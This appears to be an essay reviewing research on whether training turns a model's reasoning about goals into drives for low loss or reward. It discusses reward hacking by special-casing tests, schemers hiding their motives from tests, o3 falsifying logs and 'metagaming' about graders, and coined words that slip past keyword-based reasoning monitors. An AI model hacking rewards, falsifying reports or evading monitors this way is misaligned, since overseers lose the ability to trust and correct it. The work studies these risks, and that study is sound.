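*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how language models trained by ordinary next-token prediction solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. It found no general procedure for subtraction. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and each raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern. No single neuron determined the answer, but the correct one got support from the most neurons. This kludge of heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy and was already the main source of it early in training.

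Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, choosing moves without outside search. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple classifier could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. They also altered the activations to test whether the network uses this information, which the classifier alone can't show. Changes on the squares of future moves disrupted the choice of the current move far more than changes elsewhere usually did.

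Anthropic found both patterns in one language model in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented possible rhyme words before starting the second line, and changing that representation changed the line. When the same model added two numbers, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had added them, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

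So training doesn't turn everything into reflexes, even within a single forward pass. Look-ahead survives where it helps choose the output, as in chess and rhyme. Reasoning from G to low loss doesn't help choose between `i` and `0` in normal training, so these results offer no comparable reason for it to survive. But they weaken the idea that a network can't contain anything like a goal. A model that can represent a rhyme and write towards it might also be able to represent a low loss and predict towards that.

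In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes drawn in text. They could decode plans several moves long from the model's activations before it wrote any reasoning. After it had reasoned, the activations contained more information about the next move and less about the longer plan.

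In one maze the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. About 3% of its moves were mistakes, and three quarters of those were steps towards the key. In a third maze, with two equally short routes, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

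This suggests that the model came to value keys for their own sake, but habit would explain the behaviour just as well. Keys nearly always have a use in games and puzzles, and a model that read thousands of these in training may move towards a key without valuing it. The model also collected the key in only 17% of runs, and an agent that really wanted keys would have done so far more often.

### Removing the prompt that supplied the motive

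In all these experiments, the reasoning concerned the task, but Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) came closer to removing a motive in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to solve coding problems and gave it some test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by writing an exception for that particular input. They counted this special-casing as a hack.

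The experiment had four steps:

1. They added a prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case wrong ones, and warning that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt the model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a second language model to filter out any remaining hacks. Azarbal also checked by hand and removed two or three that the filter had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning.
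3. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the prompt still attached, and another copy with the prompt removed.
4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind, with and without the prompt.

The copy trained with the prompt hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest solutions. The copy trained without it hacked significantly more, even though none of its training examples contained a hack.

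The written reasoning seems to explain this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests. In 32%, the model stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but the faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model spotted the mistake, considered building a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. This reasoning was a response to the prompt's instruction, so a model trained on it without the prompt learns to start thinking about the tests unasked.

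A hidden trace of the model that wrote the examples, which only a copy of that model would pick up, can't fully explain these results. To test this explanation, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. A hidden trace may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

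The mixed results also suggest that training had two competing effects. The reasoning trained the models to think about passing tests, while the solutions trained them to be honest in the end. Models that rarely hacked had more to learn from the reasoning, and those that often hacked had more to learn from the solutions. One commenter expected longer training to eventually reduce hacking in all of them.

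Turner took the result as support for the 2022 argument, because what the model learned depended on why it had acted and not only on what it did. Another commenter distinguished the claim that training may strengthen the reasoning a model writes down from the claim that it may strengthen the internal computation that led the model to write it. The experiment is about written reasoning, which was part of the text the model learned to produce. Gradient descent makes those words more likely by whatever change is easiest, which could involve a different computation from the original one. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would help separate the two claims, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test.

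The prompt gave the model a reason to pass the tests by offering reward. When the researchers removed the prompt, and with it that reason, the model's focus on passing tests persisted and even grew. This is roughly what the argument for a loss drive predicts, since it holds that a means can become an end. But the researchers tested only one kind of coding problem, plus a multiple-choice version of it, so they couldn't tell a general aim from a habit of looking at the tests. A model aiming at the score would stop special-casing the visible tests if it were told that the grader would ignore them and use others, while a model with only the habit would continue.

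Despite its title, the experiment used no reinforcement learning. The model learned to predict the 146 examples, so the updates were the same kind as in pretraining. Web text resembles those examples in that its writers also had motives the text doesn't state, such as getting a good mark for an essay. A predictor might pick up those writers' concerns from how they reason, as GPT-4o-mini picked up a concern with tests. But those concerns would rarely include a language model's loss, so this route is unlikely to produce a loss drive.

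The effect also works in the other direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates answers under a prompt discouraging misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as if the prompt had allowed it. Models trained this way were less likely to learn special-casing, flattery or overwriting the code that evaluates them, even when the training signal mistakenly rewarded these behaviours.

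### Deleted reasoning and invisible reasoning

When a model stops writing out its reasoning, it may have lost that reasoning or may still be using it internally. The multiplication network kept a version of its intermediate steps, while the model that learned the last-letter task probably never had its teacher's steps. This difference matters for the dispute about loss because a model that reasons silently from G to low loss is still a schemer, and its motive has not been compressed.

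As models have improved, it has become easier for them to reason without writing the reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how training affects people's ability to monitor a model through its written reasoning. It measured this indirectly, through how much the model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase that control. Some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does lower perplexity in the base model (the model produced by pretraining).

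Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average training loss, so the average loss of 1.21 in the four-word example is a perplexity of about 3.35. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.35 equally likely words. OpenAI's finding therefore means that lower pretraining loss tends to come with more capacity for silent reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this capacity.

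That correlation doesn't show what models use the capacity for, and most of it presumably goes into better answers. But it does make the absence of written reasoning weaker evidence that a model didn't reason. It was reasonable to suspect a shortcut when a model in 2024 solved a hard problem without writing anything, but a model in late 2026 may have worked the problem out internally.

Some newer architectures also relax the limit on steps per token. According to press reports that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers more than once. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports OpenAI's view that neither this design nor direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the model's greater ability to work without written reasoning. Still, extra passes through the layers leave more room for reasoning about G alongside the task.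 Competition for depth was the main source of speed pressure in pretraining, so looping should weaken the case for compression of any kind.

Further training can make compressed reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that carries information about their own output. For example, if a model answers yes and no equally often, and someone who reads its reasoning can guess the answer 90% of the time, the reasoning supplies about 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor, in one case because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three.

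The reward would favour any reasoning that predicted the answer, even if the model had newly invented it. A model could earn the reward by announcing early on that it was about to say yes. This doesn't establish that the compressed model had kept its reasons and only needed an incentive to write them down, in the way that overtrained rats turned out to have kept what they knew about the food.

The two situations from the code example offer a better test because they depend on what the model does, not what it writes. An experimenter would need a model that predicts well because low loss serves G, and could confirm this by checking that it predicts worse after learning that its developers will retire it. The experimenter would then gradually remove the written reasoning, as Deng and colleagues did, and repeat the test. If the retirement notice still makes the predictions worse, the model is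 still reasoning about G without writing it out. If the notice no longer has that effect, the buggy script would show whether a loss drive or heuristics had replaced the reasoning.

Azarbal and colleagues used part of this design. However, their model's motive came from a prompt, so they could remove it by deleting a few lines, which is easier than removing a goal from the weights.

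## The selection models of 2025 and 2026 on which shortcut wins

In the compression experiments, researchers chose which steps to delete. Nobody chooses in ordinary training, so predicting what would remain requires a theory of how computations gain or lose influence. Since late 2025, several groups have adapted such a theory from evolution. In these models, a motive gains influence in a network to the extent that the behaviour it produces scores well. The models describe reinforcement learning, and some of their conclusions about reward depend on conditions that pretraining doesn't meet.

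### How training could select a motive

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts with "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a network that influence its behavior. A pattern can be as narrow as a circuit that triggers reaching for trash when trash is in view, or as broad as a desire for reward. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that produce rewarded actions. Under this theory, a network should therefore end up with patterns that cause their own selection. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends this vocabulary for alignment research in general because it may fit how training works.

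One rough way to measure a pattern's influence is to remove it and see how far the output probabilities move. If the code model gives `i` a probability of 0.9 with the pattern and 0.6 without it, and we treat all other tokens as one, the shift is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the probability stays at 0.9 without the pattern, the pattern's influence is zero. So a network could contain a wish for low loss and still produce `i` from habit alone. The wish would have no influence on that token, and training on the token would do little to support it.

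Mallen and Shlegeris work through the case of a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests it passes plus a rating from a reward model, a second network that scores outputs. In simplified form, their causal graph is a chain:

actions → tests passed and reward-model rating → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

To see how well a motive does under selection, find the thing it aims at on the graph. Then ask whether an agent that pursued this thing competently would also bring about its own influence in deployment. Three families of motive do so as fully as possible:

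- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. A loss drive is the nearest equivalent for a predictor.
- Schemers want something further along, such as a world with more paperclips in it, and they need influence in deployment to get it.
- Kludges want a mixture of things from earlier in the chain. An agent might want to pass correct tests, pass faulty tests and please the reward model, in whatever proportions earn the most reward.

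An agent that wants only to pass correct tests gives up the reward available from faulty ones. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" very broadly, to describe behaviour without making any claim about the mechanism behind it. They would count "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" as a motive, so their kludges include task heuristics.

Training strengthens some motives only when the agent has no better way to satisfy them. Suppose an agent wants a high reward figure in the log files. If it can edit the files, doing so gives the motive no selection advantage, because training uses the reward itself and not the logged copy. If it can't edit them, it has to pass the tests to get a high figure, and training strengthens the motive. A predictor that wanted a low loss figure on its developers' screens would be like the agent that can't edit the files throughout pretraining,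 when predicting well is all it can do.

The families behave differently when developers run what Mallen and Shlegeris call honest tests, which credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, although it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A fitness-seeker that wants influence in deployment declines so that its motives stay hidden, and a schemer has the same reason to decline. These tests can be hard to use. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model in which nearly any mention of reward set off long reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think, and the results could be interpreted in almost any way.

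Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that models already hard-code test answers and play down problems in their work. It says this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. A kludge could also produce all of this behaviour.

All three families can earn full reward, so selection by behaviour can't distinguish between them. Mallen and Shlegeris group most of the other considerations under "implicit priors", including how simple a goal is, how many different goals would produce the same behaviour, and what the network had already learned in pretraining. Compression also belongs there, since it preserves the outputs on the training data. Mallen and Shlegeris also doubt that training will push any model to full reward, so a motive that earns slightly less could still win if the priors favour it.

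### What speed favours

Mallen and Shlegeris claim that reinforcement learning might favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a fitness-seeker can skip the reasoning from a long-term goal to the usefulness of being selected. This is the old argument for a loss drive, and Carlsmith estimated that skipping the reasoning saves roughly 0.1% of a model's computation. Mallen and Shlegeris also claim that the same preference for speed might favour kludges over both, because habits tied to a context are faster still. In that case, the model would not end up with a loss drive.

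Kludges are also more reliable when a model understands little about its situation. A motive to perform a specific action, such as closing a bracket, needs no planning. To act on a desire for more paperclips in fifty years, a model has to judge correctly what will produce them, and one bad judgement during training can lead to an update against the whole motive. Models make many bad judgements early in training, so this advantage of kludges is greatest while the network is forming its basic skills.

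A reader of the post questioned whether speed was a prior at all, arguing that slowness can count against a computation only by lowering reward, which would make it an ordinary selection pressure. The person who replied agreed about length penalties but thought that other speed preferences don't show up in reward. They pointed to the hard cap that depth sets and, as Carlsmith had, to the possibility that gradient descent favors shorter computations.

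This distinction affects where compression could happen. A selection pressure would remove reasoning about G only at hard tokens that strain the network's capacity, whereas a built-in leaning toward short computations would also act at easy tokens such as `i`. The reply offered this leaning as a possibility and gave no evidence for it. Without that leaning, the case for compression rests on the hard tokens. However, if a single circuit reasons about G at every token, removing it to do better on the hard tokens would end that reasoning at every token.

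### What disuse would remove

The post also gives a separate explanation, unrelated to speed, of how a means could become an end. A schemer may never need to do anything during training except get reward. The parts of the network that would make it do something else would then go unused, and they could waste away until only the pursuit of reward remains. A model that complies during training but plans to stop later would need extra circuitry for stopping, and the network would be simpler without it.

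Gradient descent wouldn't do this alone, because it leaves the weights of an inactive part unchanged. Something else has to change them, such as new learning that reuses the same weights or a penalty on large weights. If a penalty shrinks an unused weight by 0.01% at each step, about 37% of the weight is left after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

However, a schemer's search for opportunities serves some purpose, because the schemer has to search to conclude that the time to defect hasn't come. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting point shapes reinforcement learning, suggests another way training could remove scheming. A schemer has some chance of defecting, so its motive predicts the rewarded action a little less well than a sincere motive does. Credit could then shift gradually to the sincere motive, even if that motive started out much weaker.

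The code model has a part that would make it stop predicting well if low loss no longer served G. That part never acts during pretraining, because the retirement notice never arrives, so disuse would remove it. The model would then aim at low loss whatever happened to G, as the argument for a loss drive predicts.

But a loss drive also has a part that never acts in pretraining, the part that would put probability on `0` because a buggy script rewards it. If disuse removes the schemer's unused part, it should remove this one too, leaving a model that predicts the text. Reinforcement learning is different because its graders are sometimes wrong. When a faulty test rewards a wrong answer, getting the score requires something other than doing the task, so a circuit that follows the score gets used. Disuse therefore gives a reason for compression to stop at a drive toward reward, but not at a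 loss drive.

### Why compression might stop at a drive

The usual reason for expecting a drive for reward to persist through training is that habits don't cover every environment. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model entering a training environment for which it has no suitable habit, although it knows which actions would score well. A model with only a kludge of habits has no motive to act on that knowledge. A reward-seeker does, so it scores better, and the update strengthens reward-seeking. Training strengthens reward-seeking in every unfamiliar environment, but strengthens each habit only in the environment where it applies.

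An example with made-up numbers shows how this could outweigh the extra capacity the drive needs. Suppose a drive takes 40 units of a network's capacity to build and 1 more unit for each context where the model uses it, while a separate heuristic for each context takes 3 units. With n contexts, the drive takes 40 + n units and the heuristics take 3n, so the totals are equal when n is 20. At 10 contexts the drive takes 50 units and the heuristics take 30, but at 100 contexts the drive takes 140 and the heuristics take 300.

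The example includes capacity but not time. More contexts spread the 40 units more thinly, but they don't shorten the reasoning that a drive needs each time the model uses it. A drive that adds five steps at a token does so whether training covered ten kinds of text or ten million. Generality can beat speed only where capacity is scarcer than depth. Two models trained on the same data could therefore favor different shortcuts if one is wide and shallow, which limits its depth, and the other is narrow and deep, which limits its capacity.

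Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language modelling. Training on a passage teaches a network both the passage itself and general patterns that help predict it. The general patterns apply more widely, receive more updates, and come to make up much of what large models learn. This is good evidence that training favours generality, but the patterns in this case are about text. They include grammar, arithmetic and how arguments usually go, and none of them involves a wish for low loss.

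They also point out that a kludge might earn full reward in every environment, however many there were. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, for example a fixed reward model and several kinds of test, and the kludge could contain one motive for each.

### A toy model of diverse training

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument from generality into a small mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the probability of such reasoning, s the average reward for attempts that include it, and h the average reward for attempts that don't. Then

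expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × h

The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and h the local skill, because h comes from habits that may be useless elsewhere. The difference s − h is the skill gap.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the post writes each as a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), of a number that training can move freely. Let p = σ(z), s = σ(x) and h = σ(y). The slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so gradient ascent on the expected reward gives

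dz/dt = a × p(1 − p) × (s − h)

dx/dt = b × p × s(1 − s)

dy/dt = c × (1 − p) × h(1 − h)

The constants a, b and c, which the post calls learnabilities, set how fast the network learns each thing. In the first equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common whenever it helps, but only slowly while it is rare. In the second and third, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. So a model that rarely reasons about reward gets little practice at it, while its habits improve at nearly full speed.

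In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start with a higher average reward, provided the habits don't catch up too quickly, or it can start level and improve fast enough to pull ahead. Otherwise, the habits reach the same score first and the pressure toward reward-seeking disappears.

When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one can carry over to others. For example, a model that learns to think about the grader in a coding task may start to do so in a maths task as well. Suppose there are N identical environments, and this tendency carries over completely while local skills don't carry over at all. The tendency then grows N times as fast as it would in a single environment, while the local skills grow no faster.

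The equations show how much diversity that takes. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of about N × a × (s − h), and reward-seeking wins if 1/p gets close to zero before the habits catch up. Suppose s stays at 0.8, h starts at 0.2, and a and c are both 1. The gap s − h, added up over the time h takes to reach 0.8, is then about 3.9. A model that starts out thinking about reward in 1% of its attempts needs roughly 100/3.9, or 26, environments, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 256. These starting values are invented, but the pattern agrees with the post's main result that the diversity needed for reward-seeking to win falls along a nearly straight line, on logarithmic axes, as its initial probability rises.

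The post then simulates training on up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and in how closely they resemble each other. More diversity still favours reward-seeking, as long as thinking about reward helps on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the direct skills do.

The post acknowledges that its assumptions are simplifications. It assumes that training could reach a perfect score by either route, that an attempt either includes reward-seeking or doesn't, that gains from different environments add together, and that improvements in one skill never help the other. It also assumes that training covers every environment at once, though the author found that a curriculum of increasing difficulty made little difference to the overall results.

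The model is limited in two ways as evidence about compression. Its reward-seekers may want reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, so if reward-seeking wins, the winners could be schemers. The model also has no length penalty and doesn't represent reasoning getting shorter. It therefore gives a reason to expect a link between score and behaviour to spread, but it doesn't cover whether training would later remove the link between G and the score.

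### Costs that the model leaves out

A commenter on *Physics of RL* wanted the model to include how much training each skill takes to learn. If reward-seeking works everywhere and each local skill works in only one environment, a network should end up with reward-seeking even if it starts out rare, because one broad skill takes less training than thousands of narrow ones. But reward-seeking might work in an environment only if the network also has the local skill. In that case, the network has to learn the local skills anyway and would do better to keep improving them.

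If the drive needs every heuristic as well as its own machinery, its total under the made-up numbers is 40 + 4n, compared with 3n for the heuristics alone. The drive's total is always larger, and the difference grows with each added context.

The code model looks like this second case, since it needs knowledge of loops whatever its goals, and that knowledge is enough to produce the token. A drive saves capacity only where general reasoning can replace stored knowledge, for instance when a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar notation from a few lines. Even then, the saving comes from the reasoning, and a model whose goal is to get the text right could use that reasoning equally well.

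*Physics of RL*, by contrast, mentions in a footnote a more realistic version of its model, in which local skills also raise the reward from reward-seeking. It predicts that reward-seeking would win more easily there because it can use all the local skills already learned. Both points could hold, since sharing skills removes reward-seeking's disadvantage in skill but also much of what it could add.

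The same commenter noted that being useful in many environments doesn't define reward-seeking, since arithmetic is too and has nothing to do with reward. In the post's equations, anything that raises the score and transfers well could take the place of p. Another reader suggested that thinking explicitly about reward may lead a model to explore better strategies and so learn faster, but added that narrow drives could have the same advantage if they make good strategies more obvious.

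The author proposes testing the selection model on language models built for the purpose. Researchers would choose tasks on which thinking about reward helps by a known amount, train on each task separately to measure how far the tendency carries over to other tasks, and then train on increasingly large sets of tasks. Existing training runs are a poor substitute because they differ in too many ways. Reward-seeking rose during OpenAI's o3 run, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3. But the two models differ in far more than the diversity of their training.

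### When two motives score equally

If a drive and a set of habits score equally well, there is no skill gap to decide between them. The starting point can decide instead, as a toy model that Geodesic published in 2026 shows. Let πₖ be the share of attempts that come from motive k, rₖ its average reward, and r̄ the average over all attempts. If the shares come from raw scores in the usual way, each step changes motive k's raw score in proportion to

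πₖ × (rₖ − r̄)

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts come from a reward drive and 18% from good habits, all earning a reward of 1, while the other 80% fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.2. With a step size of 1, the drive's raw score rises by 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 and the habits' raw score rises by 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144. This step takes the habits from 9 times as common as the drive to about 10.2 times. Geodesic proves that in the continuous version of this process, the ratio keeps growing as long as some other action scores worse.

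*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method widely used for language models, with a grader that makes mistakes. The outcome depends on the rate at which the grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.6, so wrong answers die out and the right answer that was most probable at the start takes over. If the difference is negative, training favors wrong answers, and one of them takes over.

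The hypothetical predictor begins with its whole chain of reasoning in charge, so the chain should therefore stay in charge if it, the drive and the habits all score the same. Training would then compress the chain only if a shorter computation had some advantage, though a small one can be enough given time. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns 0.8 and cheating earns 1. A model that starts out rarely cheating first learns to work honestly, and turns to cheating only after much more training.

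The rule also applies to prediction if a network combines its patterns by a weighted average. Let wₖ be the weight of pattern k, Pₖ the probability it gives to the actual token, and P the weighted average of these probabilities. The slope of ln P with respect to the raw score behind wₖ is wₖ(Pₖ/P − 1). Two patterns that predict equally well move in proportion to their weights, so the stronger one gains more. This favours the habits, which get a head start in pretraining. Real networks don't separate their patterns so neatly, and Geodesic's model has only one task, so it can't show whether a diversity of tasks would overcome that head start.

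A motive can also become more common in training without causing any success. Suppose reasoning about reward appears in 20% of attempts, which succeed 70% of the time, while the rest succeed 60% of the time. If training weighted the attempts by reward, the share with such reasoning would rise to 0.14/0.62, or about 23%. It would rise by the same amount if the reasoning had no effect on success and just tended to accompany careful work.

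Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. It divides the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how the trait varies with success, and transmission, which is how the trait changes as it is passed on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation while training a language model on school maths problems, treating features of the network's internal activity as traits. A feature's initial association with reward helped predict the direction in which it would change, and control features with almost no association stayed close to their initial levels overall. The size of the changes was harder to predict from the starting point.

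In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures how much different training pressures contribute to a trait's spread. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it in several reinforcement learning pipelines. Measurements like these could eventually show whether reasoning about a score spreads because it helps or because it occurs alongside other traits that do.

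### A drive that runs on habits

Mallen and Shlegeris credit Vivek Hebbar with observing that a model with a broad motive can also rely on trained habits, as long as it can override them when appropriate. Without that ability, it would behave just like a kludge.

Such a code model would write `i` from habit in nearly every loop. Its wish for low loss would change what it wrote only when something, such as documentation of the buggy script, suggested that the usual token would score badly, and it would then write `0` instead. People managed something similar in the key-pressing experiment when they had time to prepare.

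This arrangement avoids most of the extra computation that speed pressure penalizes. In the earlier example of a length penalty, explaining why reward is useful would lower the model's average reward by 0.002 instead of 0.2 if the model did so only when something looked wrong, say in one attempt out of a hundred. The reduction in computation is less clear inside a single forward pass, because the network has to check for warning signs at every token.

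The mixed model takes more capacity than habits alone because it stores both the habits and the drive. Training favors it only if it makes up for that extra capacity in situations where thinking about the score scores higher than following the habits. Faulty tests in reinforcement learning create such situations, as does a steady supply of new environments. If these situations are rare enough, the model stops using the drive to override its habits, and only a kludge of habits remains.

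It also blurs the two speed claims. Habits may be faster than a drive, but that doesn't show that they replace it, because the drive can stay in the network while habits handle routine tasks. An experimenter who tested only familiar tasks would see a kludge. To find the drive, they would need a situation strange enough to trigger the override and a model capable enough to notice what was strange about it.

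### Diversity for a predictor trained on nearly all text

Pretraining covers about as many different contexts as training can. That would seem to put it far past the 20 contexts in the break-even example, and well inside the region where *Physics of RL* predicts that reward-seeking wins.

The scoring, however, hardly varies, because every token in every document goes through the same loss function. Mallen and Shlegeris suggested that one motive per reward function might be enough for full reward. A predictor has one loss function, and the motive "get the next token right" serves it on every token. Predicting such varied text takes a great deal of knowledge and some very general methods for using it, but the model doesn't need a further motive to choose between different ways of scoring.

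The equation for p also shows this, because diversity multiplies the skill gap and so has an effect only when the gap isn't zero. In reinforcement learning, thinking about the grader can reveal that a test is faulty or that a reward model favors long answers, and the model can use this to score higher. In pretraining, the grader is the rest of the document. To lower its loss, a model has to work out what the document contains next, which a model with no interest in loss does anyway. The gap is then zero, and diversity has no effect. If the extra thought uses layers that the prediction needs, the gap is negative, and greater diversity makes the habit of thinking about loss decline faster.

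Knowledge of the training process, such as how developers filter their data, could create a small positive gap in some places. But this is knowledge about where the text came from, and a network can use it without wanting its loss to be low, just as it can use the fact that a page is from a cookbook.

The gap could widen if developers scored predictions in several different ways, or separately rewarded the reasoning a model writes before each token. Under *RLP*'s reward, for example, a model could in principle gain by reasoning about the slowly updated copy of itself that it has to beat. Such training starts to resemble the reinforcement learning that these selection models describe, which strengthens their case for a drive toward the score.

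## What the measurements of 2026 show about models reasoning about their scores

The selection models predict that thinking about the score will spread during reinforcement learning if it helps a model earn reward. In 2026 two studies looked for this in the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Both used checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, from a part of training that rewarded success on hard tasks and came before any safety training. The first study examined what the checkpoints wrote while reasoning, and the second changed what they believed about their graders. Both studies concern reward, and neither measured whether a model cares about its prediction loss.

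### More thoughts about graders in the same space

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked how often o3 reasoned about who might be scoring or watching it when the task hadn't raised the subject. They called this "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for choosing a move using knowledge from outside the story. One checkpoint, given a coding task it couldn't complete, reasoned about what hidden tests would run after it submitted an answer and whether they would detect its workaround.

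Metagaming became more common over the run, both in alignment tests and in OpenAI's own hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the situation looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no such tests. The checkpoints did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from test ones when asked, so the model had probably just become more inclined to think about testing.

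The most direct evidence on compression comes from an environment called Log Falsification, where the model can avoid a penalty by changing readings that exceed a limit. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily there while the reasoning stayed about the same length. So longer reasoning can't explain the rise, and training evidently didn't trim the metagaming to save space. The strength of this evidence depends on how heavily the run penalized long reasoning, which the study doesn't establish.

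In the 2026 measurements, models came to reason more about what a grader would accept. This reasoning connects the goal of a good score to a choice of output, and it can earn reward by helping the model work out what to do. The argument for a loss drive requires training to remove a different step, in which the model reasons that a good score would serve some further goal. The transcripts give little indication of how common that step was to begin with. In one, a checkpoint wrote about maximizing the final reward of the conversation and gave no reason for wanting to. Training may have removed the reason, or the model may never have had one, or it may have had one and not written it down.

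The model also came to use some words with private meanings. As training went on, it used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to mean something outside the scenario that was judging the model. This is a mild kind of compression that shortens the text without removing the concern with graders. A monitor that searches for the word "reward" would miss that concern.

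Metagaming also depended on the task. One of the researchers later added that it was almost absent from very simple Python problems and one-off chat questions.

### Gone, unspoken or turned into habit

Before release, o3 went through further training, including safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model in several environments, and found that the change in the share of samples with metagaming varied widely by environment.

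| Environment | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In Log Falsification, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to write about its grader.

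A third possibility, which the heuristic side of the dispute would expect, is that the model first worked out that graders punish false logs and then, after enough training, reported logs honestly in scenarios of this kind out of habit. It would have no silent reasoning about graders and no general commitment to honesty. Researchers could distinguish this from silent reasoning with a new scenario in which the model believes its grader rewards false logs. Only a model that still consulted its beliefs about the grader would start falsifying logs.

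The other two rows count against any general rule that later training removes such reasoning. In the quiz, it more than doubled.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also found that the released o3 scored lower than the late checkpoint. One commenter there tentatively concluded that capabilities training creates a drive toward reward or looking good, that safety training undoes or masks it, and that more reinforcement learning probably brings it back. OpenAI has seen reasoning about reward increase again when safety-trained models received more capabilities training, but hasn't studied this in depth. It would be worth measuring how quickly the reasoning returns. If it returns much faster than it first appeared, the network probably kept some of the machinery that produces it.

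### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what causes an action, so Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. For a question of coding style, the procedure was:

1. They described a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A language model expanded this description into thousands of articles, memos and papers.
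2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint to predict these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, leadership wants loops) − rate(grader wants loops, leadership wants comprehensions)

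A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. A model that writes comprehensions out of habit, regardless of what anyone wants, has a gap near zero.

The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers kept these beliefs out of the prompt because capable models become suspicious. When a grader's wishes conflicted with a user's in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated this as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

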